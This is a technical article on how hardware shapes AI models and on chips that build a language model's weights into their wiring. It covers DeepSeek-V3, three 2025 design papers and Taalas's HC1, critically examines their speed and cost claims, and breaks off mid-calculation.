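Elektor's *When Models Start Dictating the Hardware* describes how chipmakers now fit hardware to AI models, whereas programmers used to fit software to hardware. Developers still adapt their models to hardware, too. The best-documented example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how the available chips influenced the model's design.

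DeepSeek had 2,048 NVIDIA H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA had altered to comply with export regulations. The H800's links to neighbouring GPUs carry 400 GB a second instead of the H100's 900. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but, as a mixture of experts, uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training it took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token.

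DeepSeek also saved memory and time by training with 8-bit floating-point numbers, a format called FP8, where most developers used 16 bits. Eight bits can't represent both very large and very small values, so the team divided the numbers into groups of 128 and gave each group its own scaling factor. An extreme value would then reduce the precision of only the others in its group. In trials on models with 16 and 230 billion weights, accuracy fell by less than 0.25% relative to 16-bit training.

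The GPUs supported this only partly. When they added FP8 products, they kept 13 binary digits after the point and cut off the rest, which made the training of large models less stable. They also couldn't apply the scaling factors inside their matrix units, so partial results had to move to other circuits and back. Zhao and colleagues ask chipmakers to keep more digits in the sums or let users choose how many. They also ask for built-in support for scaling factors, which NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, already had.

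DeepSeek developed a logarithmic number format for sending data between GPUs. In tests on models with about 7 billion weights, the 8-bit version was more accurate than FP8. But the H800 has no circuits for converting to and from this format, and converting in software could add 50 to 100% to the time for sending the data, so DeepSeek dropped the format. This is a small, well-documented case of Hooker's hardware lottery.

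DeepSeek shrank the KV cache with a method called multi-head latent attention. An ordinary transformer stores two lists of numbers, keys and values, for every token and every group of attention heads. DeepSeek's model learns to compress all of a token's lists into one shorter list, and stores only that.

| Model | KV cache per token | For 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 9 GB |
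| Qwen2.5 72B | 328 KB | 42 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 66 GB |

The method costs some extra arithmetic, which is a good trade during decode, when arithmetic circuits are mostly idle.

The network between GPUs influenced even how DeepSeek-V3 chooses experts. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has 256 experts, and the model picks 8 for each token. Zhao and colleagues describe a system of eight servers, each with eight GPUs and 32 of a layer's experts. Links inside a server are about four times as fast as the network between servers. If several of a token's experts are on the same server, the system can send the token there once and pass it on over the faster links. DeepSeek therefore restricted each token to experts on at most four servers, which halves the worst-case network traffic.

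This restriction is part of the model, so it applies wherever the model runs. If the best eight experts for a token are on five servers, the model has to use a different set. Zhao and colleagues say they tested how the routing rule affects accuracy, but they give a figure only for FP8.

Network links also limit how fast the finished model can answer. Zhao and colleagues calculate the limit for a system with one expert on each GPU, with every GPU handling 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts, because one additional expert processes every token. It consists of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way to an expert and two on the way back:

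(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes ÷ 50 GB per second = 121 microseconds

The system handles two batches in turn, so that one can compute while the other uses the network. Each layer therefore takes twice as long, or 242 microseconds, and all 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 67 tokens a second. With NVIDIA's newer system of 72 closely linked GPUs, which carries 900 GB a second, the limit rises to about 1,200. The paper stresses that this second figure is purely theoretical, and real systems also lose time to delays that the formula leaves out. But the calculation shows that building the weights into the wiring would not make a large mixture of experts arbitrarily fast, because the chips would still have to exchange data.

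DeepSeek partly compensated with a form of speculative decoding. A small extra layer predicts one more token ahead, and the model accepts 80 to 90% of these predictions, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

Most of DeepSeek's other requests to chipmakers concern moving data. During training, up to 20 of the processing units on each GPU handled communication instead of calculation, so the team wants a separate processor for that job. It also wants a single network in place of the fast and slow ones, and memory stacked directly on top of the processor. None of these requests is for a chip that runs only DeepSeek's architecture. Zhao and colleagues even name possible replacements for standard attention, including Mamba-2, because standard attention needs steeply more computation as the text gets longer.

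### How well the transformer lasted

In 2024 Etched justified its bet on transformers by pointing out that GPT-2, from 2019, and Llama 3, from 2024, had nearly identical architectures and differed mainly in scale. It expected architectures to stay similar, because training runs were becoming too expensive to risk on an untested design and because everyone's software and hardware already suited transformers.

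Most of the basic structure survived up to 2026. The table compares later developments with Llama 3, the model in Etched's test, and shows how each would affect a hypothetical chip built for exactly Llama 3's layout.

| Part of the model | What happened by 2026 | Effect on a chip built only for Llama 3's layout |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, stacked layers, one token after another | Largely unchanged | None |
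| Number formats | Developers moved from 16 bits to 8 in training, and to 4 for some finished models | The chip still works but gains less speed |
| Attention | DeepSeek compressed the KV cache; other designs skip parts of the text | The chip fails if its circuits assume one cache layout |
| Feed-forward network | Many large models became mixtures of experts | The chip fails if it sends every token through the same weights |
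| Type of layer | Some models replaced part of their attention with state-space or similar layers | The chip fails |

A chip this narrow would have had trouble running DeepSeek-V3, which came out within six months of Sohu's announcement and changed both the attention and the feed-forward network. Etched said that Sohu would handle "tweaks to future models", but it never published enough detail to show whether that included these two changes. Sohu might have handled them, since both consist mostly of matrix multiplications.

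Hybrid models are a harder case because their new layers require different operations and use memory differently. A state-space layer keeps a fixed-size summary that it updates after each token, instead of a growing KV cache. In September 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, which replaces three quarters of its attention layers with a related kind of layer. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, released a hybrid model in January 2025 but went back to full attention in its next generation that October. Chen and colleagues still expect future models to combine attention with state-space models and other designs.

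All these examples come from companies that publish their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about the architecture of their best models, so outsiders can't tell how much frontier models have changed. The evidence suggests that the transformer lasted as a family, but that no exact version of it was safe to build into a chip that takes two or three years to develop. Etched's decision to support Mamba supports this conclusion, because the company had more reason than anyone to believe in a transformer-only chip and still chose to sell something more flexible.

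### imec's case for flexible chips

Luc Van den hove, the head of the Belgian chip research centre imec, argued in an article for imec in May 2025 that developing a chip for each model cannot keep up with AI research. New algorithms can change what a chip needs to do almost overnight, while even small hardware improvements take years. By the time a specialised chip is ready, developers may want something else, leaving its owner with a stranded asset, equipment that loses its value before it has paid for itself.

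He also expected AI systems to become more varied. A robot might combine a language model with one model for vision and another for movement, each of which runs best on different hardware. He proposed a chip made of stacked blocks with different functions, which software could reconnect to suit the latest algorithm.

Van den hove's diagnosis fits what happened to Sohu, but his remedy is less certain. Flexibility takes up space and energy, which is why Etched wanted to remove it, and he doesn't estimate how much his design would need. The one figure he gives, energy savings of up to 80%, is for placing memory on top of the processor, which would also help a fixed chip. imec develops the stacking technology he recommends, so it stands to benefit if chipmakers adopt it.

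In its 2024 announcement, Etched gave a good reason to worry less about stranded assets. It estimated that developing a chip costs $50–100 million, so if a company spends $10 billion on running a model, a chip that saves 1% pays for its own development, even if nobody wants it afterwards. But that covers only the design, and a customer who fills a data centre with such chips also pays for manufacturing, memory and racks, and could lose most of that money if model architectures change.

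A specialised chip therefore makes sense only if it repays its full cost before whatever is built into it goes out of date. A chip built for transformers in general probably has several years to do so, and one built for an exact layout may have less than one. A chip with fixed weights has only as long as customers still want that model.

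## 2025: designs that put a language model's weights in the wiring

How soon a chip with fixed weights repays its cost depends largely on how much silicon and how many photomasks the weights need. Three papers from the second half of 2025 proposed different ways of turning a language model's weights into circuitry. One design is for data centres and holds a model with 120 billion weights. The other two are for small devices and home computers and hold models of one to seven billion weights. All three papers report designs and simulations, and there is no published evidence that anyone has manufactured the chips.

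### Six billion dollars of photomasks

In August 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues worked out how to build OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b into silicon (*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*). This openly available mixture-of-experts model comes with 4-bit weights, so it is already compact for its size.

The obvious method is to give every weight its own small circuit, which multiplies the incoming number by that weight and adds the product to a total. Because the weight never changes, the multiplier can be about one-sixth the size of a general one, but the whole circuit still needs more than 200 transistors. A 5-nanometre chip holds about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, so the model would cover about 176,000 square millimetres, the area of two and a half wafers.

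A lithography machine can print at most about 850 square millimetres at a time, so the model would need more than 200 chips. Each chip would hold a different part of the model and therefore need its own set of masks. At about $30 million a set, the masks alone would cost more than $6 billion.

### Sixteen values, sixteen regions

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose depends on how few different weights there are. Four bits can represent only 16 values. In gpt-oss-120b, a typical artificial neuron computes a weighted sum of 2,880 inputs, so on average 180 inputs share each value. The circuit can add those inputs together first and multiply the total once:

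a·x₁ + a·x₂ + … + a·xₙ = a·(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

Each neuron on the chip has 16 regions, one for each possible weight, and a wire carries each input to the region for its weight. The wire's destination encodes the weight, so no memory cell stores it.

A toy neuron with eight inputs and three possible weights (3, 2 and −1) shows how this works:

| Region | Inputs wired to it | Total | Total × weight |
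|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | x₁ = 1, x₄ = 2, x₆ = 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 | x₂ = 3, x₅ = 0, x₈ = 1 | 4 | 8 |
| −1 | x₃ = 2, x₇ = 1 | 3 | −3 |

The result is 18 + 8 − 3 = 23. Multiplying each input separately gives the same answer, 3 + 6 − 2 + 6 + 0 + 9 − 1 + 2 = 23, but takes eight multiplications instead of three.

Liu and colleagues also simplify the addition. The inputs arrive one binary digit at a time, starting with the lowest, so a region only has to count how many of its wires carry a 1. The binary inputs to region 3 are 01, 10 and 11, so two of their lowest digits are 1s. Region 2 also counts two, and region −1 counts one, so the first step gives 3×2 + 2×2 − 1×1 = 9. The counts in the second step are two, one and one, which gives 3×2 + 2×1 − 1×1 = 7. The second digit is worth twice as much as the first, so this 7 counts as 14, and 9 + 14 = 23.

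For a full-sized neuron, the method replaces 2,880 multipliers with 16. It also replaces an adder for 2,880 numbers with simple counters and an adder for 16 numbers. But each calculation takes several steps instead of one.

Liu and colleagues laid out a matrix of 1,024 by 128 weights in both ways and compared their area with that of the SRAM needed to store the same weights. With one multiplier per weight, the circuit took 14.3 times the area of the SRAM. With regions and counters, it took 0.95 times the area. Unlike the SRAM, the circuit also does the arithmetic, and nothing has to be read from memory first.

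### One set of masks for sixteen chips

If the weight of x₅ in the toy neuron changes from 2 to 3, the designer moves one wire from the second region to the first and leaves every transistor in place. Likewise, if the weights in a whole chip affect only a few layers of wiring, the masks for all the other layers can be the same for every chip and for later versions of the model.

The same region sizes would not suit every neuron, because one may have 300 inputs with the weight 2 and another only 50. Liu and colleagues therefore give every neuron 106 small counters with 32 inputs each, and the wiring assigns the counters to regions. Ninety full counters would be enough for 2,880 inputs. The other 16 allow for one partly filled counter per weight value.

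The weights occupy four of the upper wiring layers, and the transistors and lower wiring are the same on every chip, so all the chips can share 60 of about 70 masks. These include the most expensive masks, which are used with extreme ultraviolet light and cost five to eight times as much as ordinary ones. Manufacturers need that light only for the finest details, which are all in the lower layers.

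The new circuit is small enough to fit the model on 16 chips. Sixteen full mask sets would cost about $480 million. Liu and colleagues estimate that sharing masks between the chips would reduce this to about $65 million, including $37 million for the masks that differ from chip to chip. To update the model, the owner would buy only those masks again, at a total cost of about $44 million including manufacturing and testing.

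This works only if the new version has the same architecture as the old one. Liu and colleagues leave changes to the number or size of layers for future work. A developer could retrain gpt-oss-120b every year and update the chips fairly cheaply, but a successor with a different architecture would need a new chip design. Over the previous two years, developers had often changed the architecture from one model to the next.

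### 249,960 tokens a second against 45

Each of the 16 chips measures 827 square millimetres, close to the largest size a machine can print, for a total of 13,232 square millimetres. The weights take up 69% of that area. Most of the rest is rewritable memory for the KV cache, circuits for attention and links between chips. In simulation, the system generates 249,960 tokens a second and 36 tokens per joule. Liu and colleagues measured 45 tokens a second for the same model on an NVIDIA H100 and 2,940 on the cloud service of Cerebras. They conclude that their design is 5,555 times as fast and 1,047 times as energy-efficient as the H100, and 85 times as fast as the Cerebras chip.

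The 249,960 tokens a second is a total across many users. The design has a separate circuit for each of the model's 36 layers and divides each layer's work into six stages, so it can process up to 216 users' tokens at the same time, each at a different stage. Each user would get about 1,160 tokens a second.

The H100 figure, on the other hand, looks like the speed for a single user, and a slow one. For each token, gpt-oss-120b uses about 5 billion of its weights. Even if those weights averaged 8 bits each, the H100's memory could deliver them about 650 times a second. With many users in a batch, the total should be higher. Liu and colleagues write that they tuned each system for maximum throughput, which is hard to reconcile with a result of 45 tokens a second. The Cerebras figure is probably also the speed for a single user. If so, Cerebras already serves each user more than twice as fast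 as the proposed chips would.

The same baseline affects the cost estimate. In the August version of the paper, the one-off cost is $184 million, including the masks. Liu and colleagues compare eight of their systems with 10,000 H100s over three years, with a new version of the model every year, and find that their design produces 8.6 times as many tokens per dollar. But they assume each H100 produces only 45 tokens a second. The advantage would disappear if each H100 produced about 390 tokens a second in total for all its users, which is not a high rate for a processor that serves users in batches.

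In a revised version from January 2026, Liu and colleagues lower the one-off cost to between $59 million and $124 million and raise the cost advantage to between 42 and 80 times. The comparison is now with H100 clusters as large as OpenAI's. The larger scale presumably helps because it spreads the cost of the masks over more chips. The revision still reports a speedup of 5,555 times, so it uses the same H100 baseline of 45 tokens a second. If the cost comparison also uses that baseline, the 42-fold advantage would disappear at about 1,900 tokens a second per H100. This makes the revised cost claim considerably more robust than the original, though it still depends on how busy the GPUs are.

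The estimates of area and power are more solid, because Liu and colleagues completed a detailed layout that passed the usual pre-manufacture checks. The weights account for only a quarter of each chip's power, partly because the model uses just 4 of its 128 experts per layer for any token. But the speed figure applies to texts of about 2,000 tokens. The chips have 5.1 GB of fast memory for the KV cache, or about 24 MB for each of 216 users, and anything that doesn't fit goes to HBM. Long conversations would therefore bring back some of the memory traffic the design is meant to avoid. Liu and colleagues have not yet added spare circuits to work around manufacturing defects, which are common on chips this large.

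### Two weights in one transistor

BitROM, which Zhang and colleagues published in September 2025, is meant for small devices that answer short questions. Like the earlier image-recognition chips, it keeps the weights in read-only memory, but it allows each weight only three values, −1, 0 and +1, or about 1.58 bits of information. BitNet, a method developed at Microsoft, trains language models with such weights from the start, and published results suggest that these models can perform about as well as ordinary models of the same size.

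With these weights, a chip doesn't need multipliers. It adds the input if the weight is +1, subtracts it if the weight is −1, and skips it if the weight is 0.

A transistor in BitROM acts as a switch with two ends, and it stores one weight at each end. The designer sets each weight by connecting that end to one of three wires, which stand for the three possible weights. To read the first weight, the chip puts a different voltage on each of the three wires at one end and switches the transistor on. The voltage that comes out at the other end shows which wire the transistor is connected to. To read the second weight, the chip does the same in the opposite direction.

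Two comparators, circuits that check whether a voltage is above or below a set level, then identify the weight. One detects zeros, so the arithmetic circuit can stay idle and save energy. The other determines whether the circuit adds or subtracts.

Earlier digital designs gave each small group of memory cells its own adders, which took up most of the chip. BitROM processes the weights one after another in small accumulators and uses a single large adder at the end, so its arithmetic and control circuits take up 4.8% of the memory block. In a simulated layout at 65 nanometres, it stores 4,967 kilobits per square millimetre, ten times as much as the ResNet-56 chip described earlier.

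For Falcon3-1B, a small model with a ternary version, Zhang and colleagues give an area of 16.71 square centimetres at 14 nanometres, plus 10.24 for on-chip memory. That would be far too large for a cheap device, but the unit is almost certainly a mistake. The model's 18 layers contain about 1.13 billion weights, or 1.79 billion bits. If area shrinks with the square of the feature size, the density at 14 nanometres is about 107 million bits per square millimetre:

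1.79 billion bits ÷ 107 million bits per mm² = 16.7 mm²

The correct figure is therefore about 17 square *millimetres*, which makes BitROM much more practical than its paper suggests. Memory doesn't always shrink as neatly as this formula assumes, but even at 65 nanometres the weights would fit on a chip of about 360 square millimetres.

However, Slim-Llama, a manufactured processor that loads ternary weights from outside the chip, performs more than twice as many arithmetic operations per joule as BitROM, even after Zhang and colleagues adjust for Slim-Llama's newer technology. BitROM has to make up the difference by not fetching weights, and the paper doesn't estimate how much energy that would save in a complete device.

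The paper estimates how much a small on-chip store for the KV cache would help. The chip reads the cache of early tokens most often, because it needs them again for every later token. In a text of 128 tokens, keeping the first 32 on the chip avoids 43.6% of all reads from outside memory. The store uses embedded DRAM, which normally needs regular refreshing. Reading this memory also refreshes it, so the cache needs no separate refresh as long as the device produces a token at least every 64 milliseconds. The saving shrinks as texts get longer, and in a text of 4,000 tokens, the first 32 would account for less than 2% of the reads.

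Zhang and colleagues also tested whether adapters can make up for the fixed weights. If W is a layer's fixed table of weights and x its input, the layer with an adapter computes:

output = Wx + B(Ax)

A and B are small tables of rewritable weights. A reduces the input to 16 numbers, and B expands them to the size of the output. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and outputs, W contains 4.2 million weights, while A and B together contain about 66,000. BitROM uses adapters only in the three parts of each layer where they help most, so they add only 0.2–0.3% to the size of the model.

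On SQuAD, a test in which models answer questions about a passage, the 7-billion-weight version of Falcon3 gave exactly the right answer 3.8% of the time without adapters and 12.1% with them. A score that gives credit for partly correct answers rose from 32.5 to 40.8. Putting adapters in all parts of each layer helped only slightly more, while putting them in the wrong parts barely helped, even though those adapters were larger than BitROM's. The results show that adapters can improve a fixed model at a particular task, but 12.1% is still low, and none of the tests required the model to learn new facts or unlearn a fault.

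### A model on a cartridge

In November, *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposed selling language models like 1980s game cartridges, under the motto "One Model, One Chip". A customer would plug a device with a built-in model into a computer and buy another device to get another model. The fixed weights would also be harder to copy than a file.

Li gives each weight its own circuit, like the naive approach to gpt-oss-120b, but tries to make the circuits very small. Shifting a binary number one place to the left doubles it, just as adding a zero to the end of a whole number multiplies it by ten. A fixed shift needs no logic gates, because the designer just connects each wire one position further along. To multiply an input x by 7, a circuit can shift x three places to get 8x, then subtract x. This takes one subtraction, while adding 4x, 2x and x takes two additions.

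Li estimates that such a circuit needs 243 logic gates, while a general circuit that multiplies and adds 8-bit numbers needs 1,180, or 4.85 times as many. Both counts seem too high. Elsewhere, Li puts a general 8-bit multiplier at only 200 to 300 gates, which would remove most of the saving. The count of 243 includes 156 gates for multiplying by a 4-bit weight, but that never takes more than one addition or subtraction, for which Li counts 16 gates in an example.

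Li also tested the idea on an FPGA, a chip whose logic users can rearrange with software. A neuron with 64 fixed multipliers needed 788 of the FPGA's logic blocks, while one with ordinary multipliers needed 1,425, or 1.81 times as many. But a small network with 16,384 fixed weights needed 170,502 blocks, which was 15 times as many as the ordinary version and three times as many as the FPGA had. Li takes this as proof that the design needs a custom chip. The more basic problem is that an ordinary processor can use one multiplier for thousands of weights in turn, so halving the size of each multiplier doesn't save space if the chip then needs a separate one for every weight.

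Li avoids this problem only by calculating the chip's area differently. Li estimates that TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, would fit on a 520-square-millimetre chip at 28 nanometres. The estimate counts 4 bits of read-only memory for each weight and leaves out the multipliers. Even then, Li's figures add up to 850 square millimetres, and the only explanation Li gives for the reduction to 520 is "optimized synthesis". If every weight had its own 243-gate circuit, with about four transistors per gate, the chip would need about a trillion transistors. Those would fill about 7,700 square millimetres even with the much denser 5-nanometre technology that Liu and colleagues use.

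The cartridge contains no rewritable memory. The computer it is plugged into stores the KV cache and calculates attention, and the two exchange data at every layer. Li puts the traffic at 832 KB per token, which even a USB connection can handle. The cartridge would finish its share of the work in 64 microseconds, but an ordinary laptop would need 50 to 100 milliseconds for attention. That would limit output to 10 to 20 tokens a second, no faster than the phone processor in Li's comparison. Li expects up to 188 tokens a second if the computer has a special processor for attention.

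Li estimates a manufacturing cost of $165 for a cartridge with Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, divided between eight chips. At 10,000 units, the masks add $250 to each cartridge. That assumes a single set of masks for about $2.5 million, but the eight chips differ because they hold different layers. Eight full sets would raise the added cost to $2,000 per cartridge. To keep the price down, Li would need the kind of mask sharing that Liu and colleagues proposed, or far more customers. Li also has not tested how 4-bit weights, or setting the smallest weights to zero, would affect the quality of the models' answers.

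### What each design takes for granted

| | Hardwired-Neurons LPU | BitROM | Immutable Tensor Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | gpt-oss-120b, 120 billion weights | Falcon3-1B, about 1 billion | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion; Llama-2-7B, 7 billion |
| **Form of a weight** | A wire to one of 16 regions | A transistor's connection to one of three wires | A circuit of shifts and additions |
| **Rewritable** | KV cache and the table that turns tokens into numbers | KV cache and adapters | Nothing on the chip; the host computer holds the KV cache |
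| **Evidence** | Full layout and simulation | Full layout of the memory block and simulation | Calculations and small FPGA tests |
| **Main assumption** | The competing GPUs are slow | Ternary models are good enough | A weight needs no more space than its bits in read-only memory |

BitROM's assumption is the most plausible for its purpose, but it shifts some of the work to the model's developer, because a ternary model needs special training. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, can use the 4-bit weights that OpenAI published. Ternary models are also small so far. The largest that Zhang and colleagues tested has 10 billion weights. In their tests, the ternary models were worse than full-precision models at predicting text but better on the question-answering task.

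The Hardwired-Neurons design could still be useful even if its assumption about slow GPUs is wrong. A fairer baseline would shrink its advantage, perhaps by a large factor, but the circuit and the method of sharing masks would still work. Li's assumption matters more, because without it the chip would be too large to make at the stated price. A more realistic version would store the weights in compact read-only memory and share arithmetic circuits among them, as BitROM does.

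### From layout to silicon

A layout that passes every check can still have faults. *Ankhdjet* (Pai, 2026) describes an attempt to take the remaining steps to a working chip with free software and an openly documented 130-nanometre process. The program, also called Ankhdjet, converts a ternary model's file into the wiring pattern for a read-only memory. Each weight is one transistor, which the program connects to a plus wire, a minus wire or neither. To read a weight, the chip charges both wires, switches the transistor on and detects which wire, if either, loses its charge.

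Pai ran the process twice with different weights and only that pattern changed, so a model can be confined to a few masks in this much simpler design too. BitROM's method of storing two weights in one transistor was not worthwhile at 130 nanometres. Using comparators to tell voltages apart also took a lot of area, because comparators have to be large to work reliably on this process. Checking only whether a wire had lost its charge took an eighth as much.

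Pai found three short circuits that the standard checks for a complete chip could not detect. In one, the connection for a weight of +1 ended exactly at the edge of its cell, where it touched the neighbouring cell's connection for −1. The checking software treated the two as one valid piece of metal. In a chip with rewritable memory, engineers can sometimes avoid a faulty part by storing data elsewhere, but if the fault is in fixed weights, the chip computes with the wrong model.

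Pai submitted a test chip for manufacture in 2026 and expects to receive it in 2027. It holds 2,048 weights, about one four-millionth of the number in Llama 3.1 8B. In August 2026, Pai surveyed related designs and listed only one manufactured chip with a model's weights fixed in its masks, the HC1 from Taalas. The survey listed no manufactured version of BitROM. Liu and colleagues still described their costs as estimates in January 2026, and Li's only hardware was the FPGA.

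## February 2026: Taalas's chip with Llama 3.1 8B built in

The HC1 comes from Taalas, a company with about two dozen employees. Ljubisa Bajic, Lejla Bajic and Drago Ignjatovic founded it in Toronto in 2023. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), all three had worked at AMD and then at Tenstorrent, a maker of programmable AI processors that Ljubisa Bajic had started. He is now Taalas's chief executive, his wife Lejla runs operations, and Ignjatovic is chief technology officer.

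The founders originally wanted to remove the barrier between memory and arithmetic, and had not planned to put weights in the wiring. Read-only memory was the only way they could see to have a product on a predictable schedule. They realised only later that it worked better than they had expected, Ljubisa Bajic told The Next Platform.

Taalas had raised $50 million by early 2024 (Elektroniktidningen, *Hårdkodad AI med galen prestanda*). On 19 February 2026, the day it presented the HC1, it announced another $169 million. That brought the total to $219 million, from investors including Quiet Capital and Fidelity (CNA, *Chip startup Taalas raises $169 million to help build AI chips*). In August 2026 AMD agreed to buy the company (SiliconANGLE, *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*, 2026).

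Bajic writes that 24 people developed the HC1 for $30 million. Etched had put the cost of developing an AI chip at $50–100 million, and heise online also considers $30 million very little for a chip of this size. Software may partly explain the low cost. NVIDIA needs large teams to make its processors run every new model well, while the HC1 runs only one. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, Taalas has just one engineer working on software, part-time.

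### Fewer than seven transistors per weight

The HC1 measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest chip that a lithography machine can print, and has about 53 billion transistors. TSMC makes it with a 6-nanometre process. Each chip sits on a card that plugs into an ordinary server and needs neither HBM nor liquid cooling. Bajic told The Next Platform that a card uses about 200 watts and a server with ten cards uses 2,500 watts. Some sources give 250 watts per card, probably because they divide the server's total, which includes the host processors, by ten.

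The chip stores the weights in mask ROM and has SRAM for the KV cache and adapters. Once the keys and values exist, the attention calculation uses no model weights, so ordinary digital circuits can handle it. Pai notes that his own design divides the work the same way.

The transistor count shows how compact the weights must be:

53 billion transistors ÷ 8 billion weights = 6.6 transistors per weight

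The 6.6 transistors per weight include everything on the chip, even the SRAM and the attention circuits. Storing the model in SRAM at 3 bits per weight, with six transistors per bit, would take 18 transistors per weight, or 144 billion in total. Giving every weight its own multiplier, the obvious method that Liu and colleagues rejected, would take more than 200 transistors per weight.

The HC1 also supports their estimate of what a better method can achieve. It holds about 10 million weights per square millimetre, averaged over the whole chip, while their simulated design for gpt-oss-120b holds about 9 million on a slightly newer process. The comparison is rough, because most of the HC1's weights probably have 3 bits instead of 4, but the HC1 provides the first evidence from a manufactured chip that such densities are possible.

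Taalas keeps part of its method secret. Bajic told The Next Platform that one transistor can store 4 bits and do the multiplication that goes with them. He called the method fully digital and "just a clever trick". Taken literally, the one-transistor claim is puzzling, since a transistor is a switch and even a small multiplier needs many transistors.

The Next Platform found 14 patents that Taalas had filed under Bajic's name. In a filing that Pai studied, each memory cell is one transistor, and the designer sets its contents by placing or leaving out a via, a vertical metal link between two layers of wiring. To save space, cells share connections to the wires that carry their signals away. The description stops at the sense amplifier, the circuit that turns a cell's weak signal into a clear 0 or 1, and doesn't cover multiplication. Pai believes that the HC1 multiplies in ordinary logic after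 the sense amplifier, but this is an inference.

Other outside readers of the filings have suggested a scheme that fits Bajic's words more closely. A shared circuit could multiply each input by all 16 possible values of a 4-bit weight and put every product on its own wire. If the input is 5 and the possible weights are 0 to 15, the wires carry 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 75. A transistor that stands for the weight 7 connects to the wire carrying 35. Choosing one of 16 wires encodes 4 bits, so the transistor both stores the weight and delivers the product. Thousands of weights in a layer use the same input, so they could share the 16 multiplications.

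This would reverse the order of Liu and colleagues' method, which adds up all the inputs that share a weight and then multiplies once. Here the circuit would multiply first, and each weight would select a result. This guess is plausible, but Taalas has not confirmed it. The HC1's weights have 3 or 6 bits, so Bajic's description of a 4-bit transistor may not match this chip exactly.

Whatever method the chip uses, it still has to add the products together. Fewer than seven transistors per weight leaves no room for a separate adder for each one, so many weights must share the same adder, one after another. At 17,000 tokens a second, each token takes 59 microseconds, or 1.8 microseconds for each of the model's 32 layers. If the chip runs at a billion clock cycles a second, each layer has about 1,800 cycles, which is enough time to share adders this way.

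### Two metal layers and two months

For each model, Taalas starts with a nearly complete chip of roughly 100 layers and customises two of the metal layers at the end, rather than designing a new chip, Bajic said in a Reuters interview that CNA published. In the early 2000s, chip companies sold similar chips called structured ASICs, which were partly finished and which customers adapted by changing only the wiring. Liu and colleagues planned to confine a model to about 10 of 70 masks, so two layers would be a considerable improvement on their design.

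Taalas says that producing a chip for a new model takes two months, but reports differ on what that includes. According to CNA, TSMC takes two months to finish manufacturing a chip for a particular model, compared with roughly six months for a processor such as NVIDIA's Blackwell. According to The Next Platform, two months is the whole time from receiving a model's weights to having working cards. If manufacturing alone takes about two months, hardly any time remains for quantizing the model, generating and checking the wiring, and packaging and testing the chips. Taalas could have automated much of that work, but The Next Platform's account needs more evidence than CNA's.

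The HC1 doesn't show how quickly Taalas can put a new model on a chip, because Taalas had to develop the common base chip before it could customise anything. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024, and the chip appeared 19 months later. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, suspected a long lead time for new models, since Taalas was still using an unusual 3-bit format and planned to move to 4 bits only in the next generation. But Taalas chose the format when it began designing the base chip, so the delay is weak evidence of how fast it could now replace one model with another. A second model on the same base would be a proper test, and in February Taalas announced one, a mid-sized reasoning model that it expected to have in its laboratory that spring.

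Changing two layers also leaves the chip's size and amount of SRAM unchanged. Taalas says the current base has room for 8 billion weights. A larger model needs several chips or a denser base, such as the planned HC2.

Taalas has not published the price of a new set of two masks. Its vice president of products, Paresh Kharya, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as adapting the chip to it, provided the customer orders a reasonable number of chips. By that ratio, adapting the chip to a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $10 million. The figure for a small model would be much lower, but the ratio may not hold, because the price of a photomask doesn't depend on what the model cost to train.

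### What 17,000 tokens a second means

Taalas's main claim is that the HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. *From LLM to Silicon* (2026), a paper on automated chip design, lists the exact figure and the speeds of competing systems running the same model. The table gives ranges for three of the systems because heise online reports slightly different numbers for them.

| System | Tokens a second for one user | Who measured it |
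|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 230 | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA B200 | 353 | Taalas |
| Groq | 594–609 | Artificial Analysis |
| SambaNova | 916–932 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cerebras | 1,936–1,981 | Artificial Analysis |
| Taalas HC1 | 16,960 | Taalas |

SambaNova is another American maker of AI processors. According to the notes to Taalas's chart, the tests used prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens each. On these figures, the HC1 is 74 times as fast as the H200 and almost nine times as fast as Cerebras's system. Bajic adds that it costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power, but doesn't say what he is comparing it with. heise online takes the comparison to be with GPUs, while CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* takes it to be with Cerebras.

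A fair comparison would use the same precision for every system. The HC1's weights have 3 or 6 bits, while NVIDIA's figure for the H200 looks like a result for 8 or 16 bits. At 3 bits per weight, the model would take up 3 GB, and a text of 2,000 tokens would add about 0.26 GB of KV cache. The H200 could read the weights and cache from memory almost 1,500 times a second, which would cut the HC1's lead from 74 times to 11 or 12.

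In practice a GPU would not get near that limit. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, tested NVIDIA's newer B300 with standard software and a model of only 1.7 billion weights. They estimate that software and the work of starting each small task add more than a millisecond to every token, however small the model. That delay alone would keep a single user below 1,000 tokens a second. They also concede that carefully tuned software would remove about half of the B300's disadvantage. Both work for Exstill, a start-up designing a rival chip, so they have an interest in making GPUs look slow. But Chen's measurements on older NVIDIA processors support the same conclusion.

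The number of users matters much more than precision, because a GPU produces far more in total when it serves people in batches. Under the formula for batches, an H200 serving 400 users at once, each with 2,000 tokens of text and everything stored in 16 bits, needs to move 121 GB per step:

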